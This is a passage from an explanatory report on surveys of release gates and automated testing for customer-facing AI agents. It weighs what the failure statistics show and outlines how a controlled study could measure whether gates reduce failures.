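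"Failure" is also a broad term. If the refund assistant gives the wrong closing time for a shop, that could count as a customer-facing failure, just like a payment to a fraudster. The surveys count companies that had at least one failure, not the number of failures or the harm they did. A company that releases more often has more chances to be counted. If each release has a 2% chance of causing a failure after passing its tests, a company that makes 34 releases a year has about a 50% chance of at least one failure.

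Those tests might still be excellent. If each release would have a 20% chance of causing a failure without them, the tests would be preventing nine failures out of ten, yet half of such companies would still report that a failure had got through. The June result would also look the same if the tests prevented nothing and releases were safer to begin with. It does show that a release can pass a company's own tests and still cause a failure.

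### Why comparisons between companies mislead

Comparing companies that test a lot with companies that test little does not solve the problem, because careful companies also notice more failures. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. In all, 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after release. Among organisations with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%. This is probably because these organisations detect problems sooner and have someone with the authority to switch an agent off, or because they run more agents, not because good governance makes agents worse.

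A survey of more than 500 practitioners by Galileo, which sells evaluation tools, suggests the opposite. Wells reports in *9 Key Findings from the State of AI Evaluation Engineering Report* that 70.3% of teams that tested 90% to 100% of their application's behaviour rated its reliability as excellent, compared with 32.4% of those that tested less than half. Better tests may have made the applications more reliable. But teams with more money and skill may have both better tests and better applications, and people who have invested heavily in testing may rate the result more generously.

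Kota also notes that in VentureBeat's October survey, respondents who let agents make changes without human review reported far more failures that testing had missed. Human review may have stopped some such failures at the other companies, but companies without it may also make more changes or use agents for harder work.

### Fewer companies plan to rely on automated results alone

A release gate can approve or block a change automatically, or it can provide test results to a person who decides. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let some changes go live on automated test results alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, and the share that expected to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%.

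In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the decline also appeared among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share in August cannot explain all of it. June's survey used a different base, but among all respondents, including those without agents, the share allowing or preparing such releases also fell, from 66% in June to 47% in August.

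Other differences between the groups could still be responsible. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and it is hard to believe that real use changed that much in a month. Many companies may well have become more cautious, but the size of the shift is very uncertain. The August figures also include a large group that had already made the change. Of the organisations with agents, 32% allowed at least some low-risk changes to go live without human review.

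### How to measure the benefit

Researchers would need to compare similar applications with and without a release gate to find out whether the gate reduces failures. An organisation with many chatbots could introduce the gate to them in random order. It would monitor all the chatbots in the same way from the start, and the people counting failures would not know which chatbots had the gate. Limits in code, such as a maximum refund, would stay on throughout so that customers kept that protection. A central agency such as GovTech, which already offers Litmus to other agencies, would be well placed to run such a study.

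The study would have to be large. If 4% of releases cause a failure without the gate and 2% do with it, researchers would need about 1,140 independent releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The refund shop, with 480 changes a year, would take almost five years to fill both groups. Releases of the same application also tend to resemble each other, which would raise the number needed. Several organisations would therefore probably have to pool their results.

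The surveys by VentureBeat, Sinch and Galileo contain no such comparison. Neither do Singapore's published case studies or Maiorano's account of a single gate.

Checking whether a gate would have caught known failures takes less work. Xiong and colleagues did this for ordinary software bugs. Their generated tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs from agents, while tests from the best existing generator detected two. A deployer could do the same with its own incidents by rebuilding the version that failed and running the gate with only the tests that existed at the time. The deployer should also include some releases that caused no trouble, to see how many the gate would have blocked. It has to do this before the provider retires the old model. A handful of incidents gives only a rough answer. If the gate would have stopped eight out of ten, its true success rate on similar incidents could be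 anywhere from 44% to 97%.
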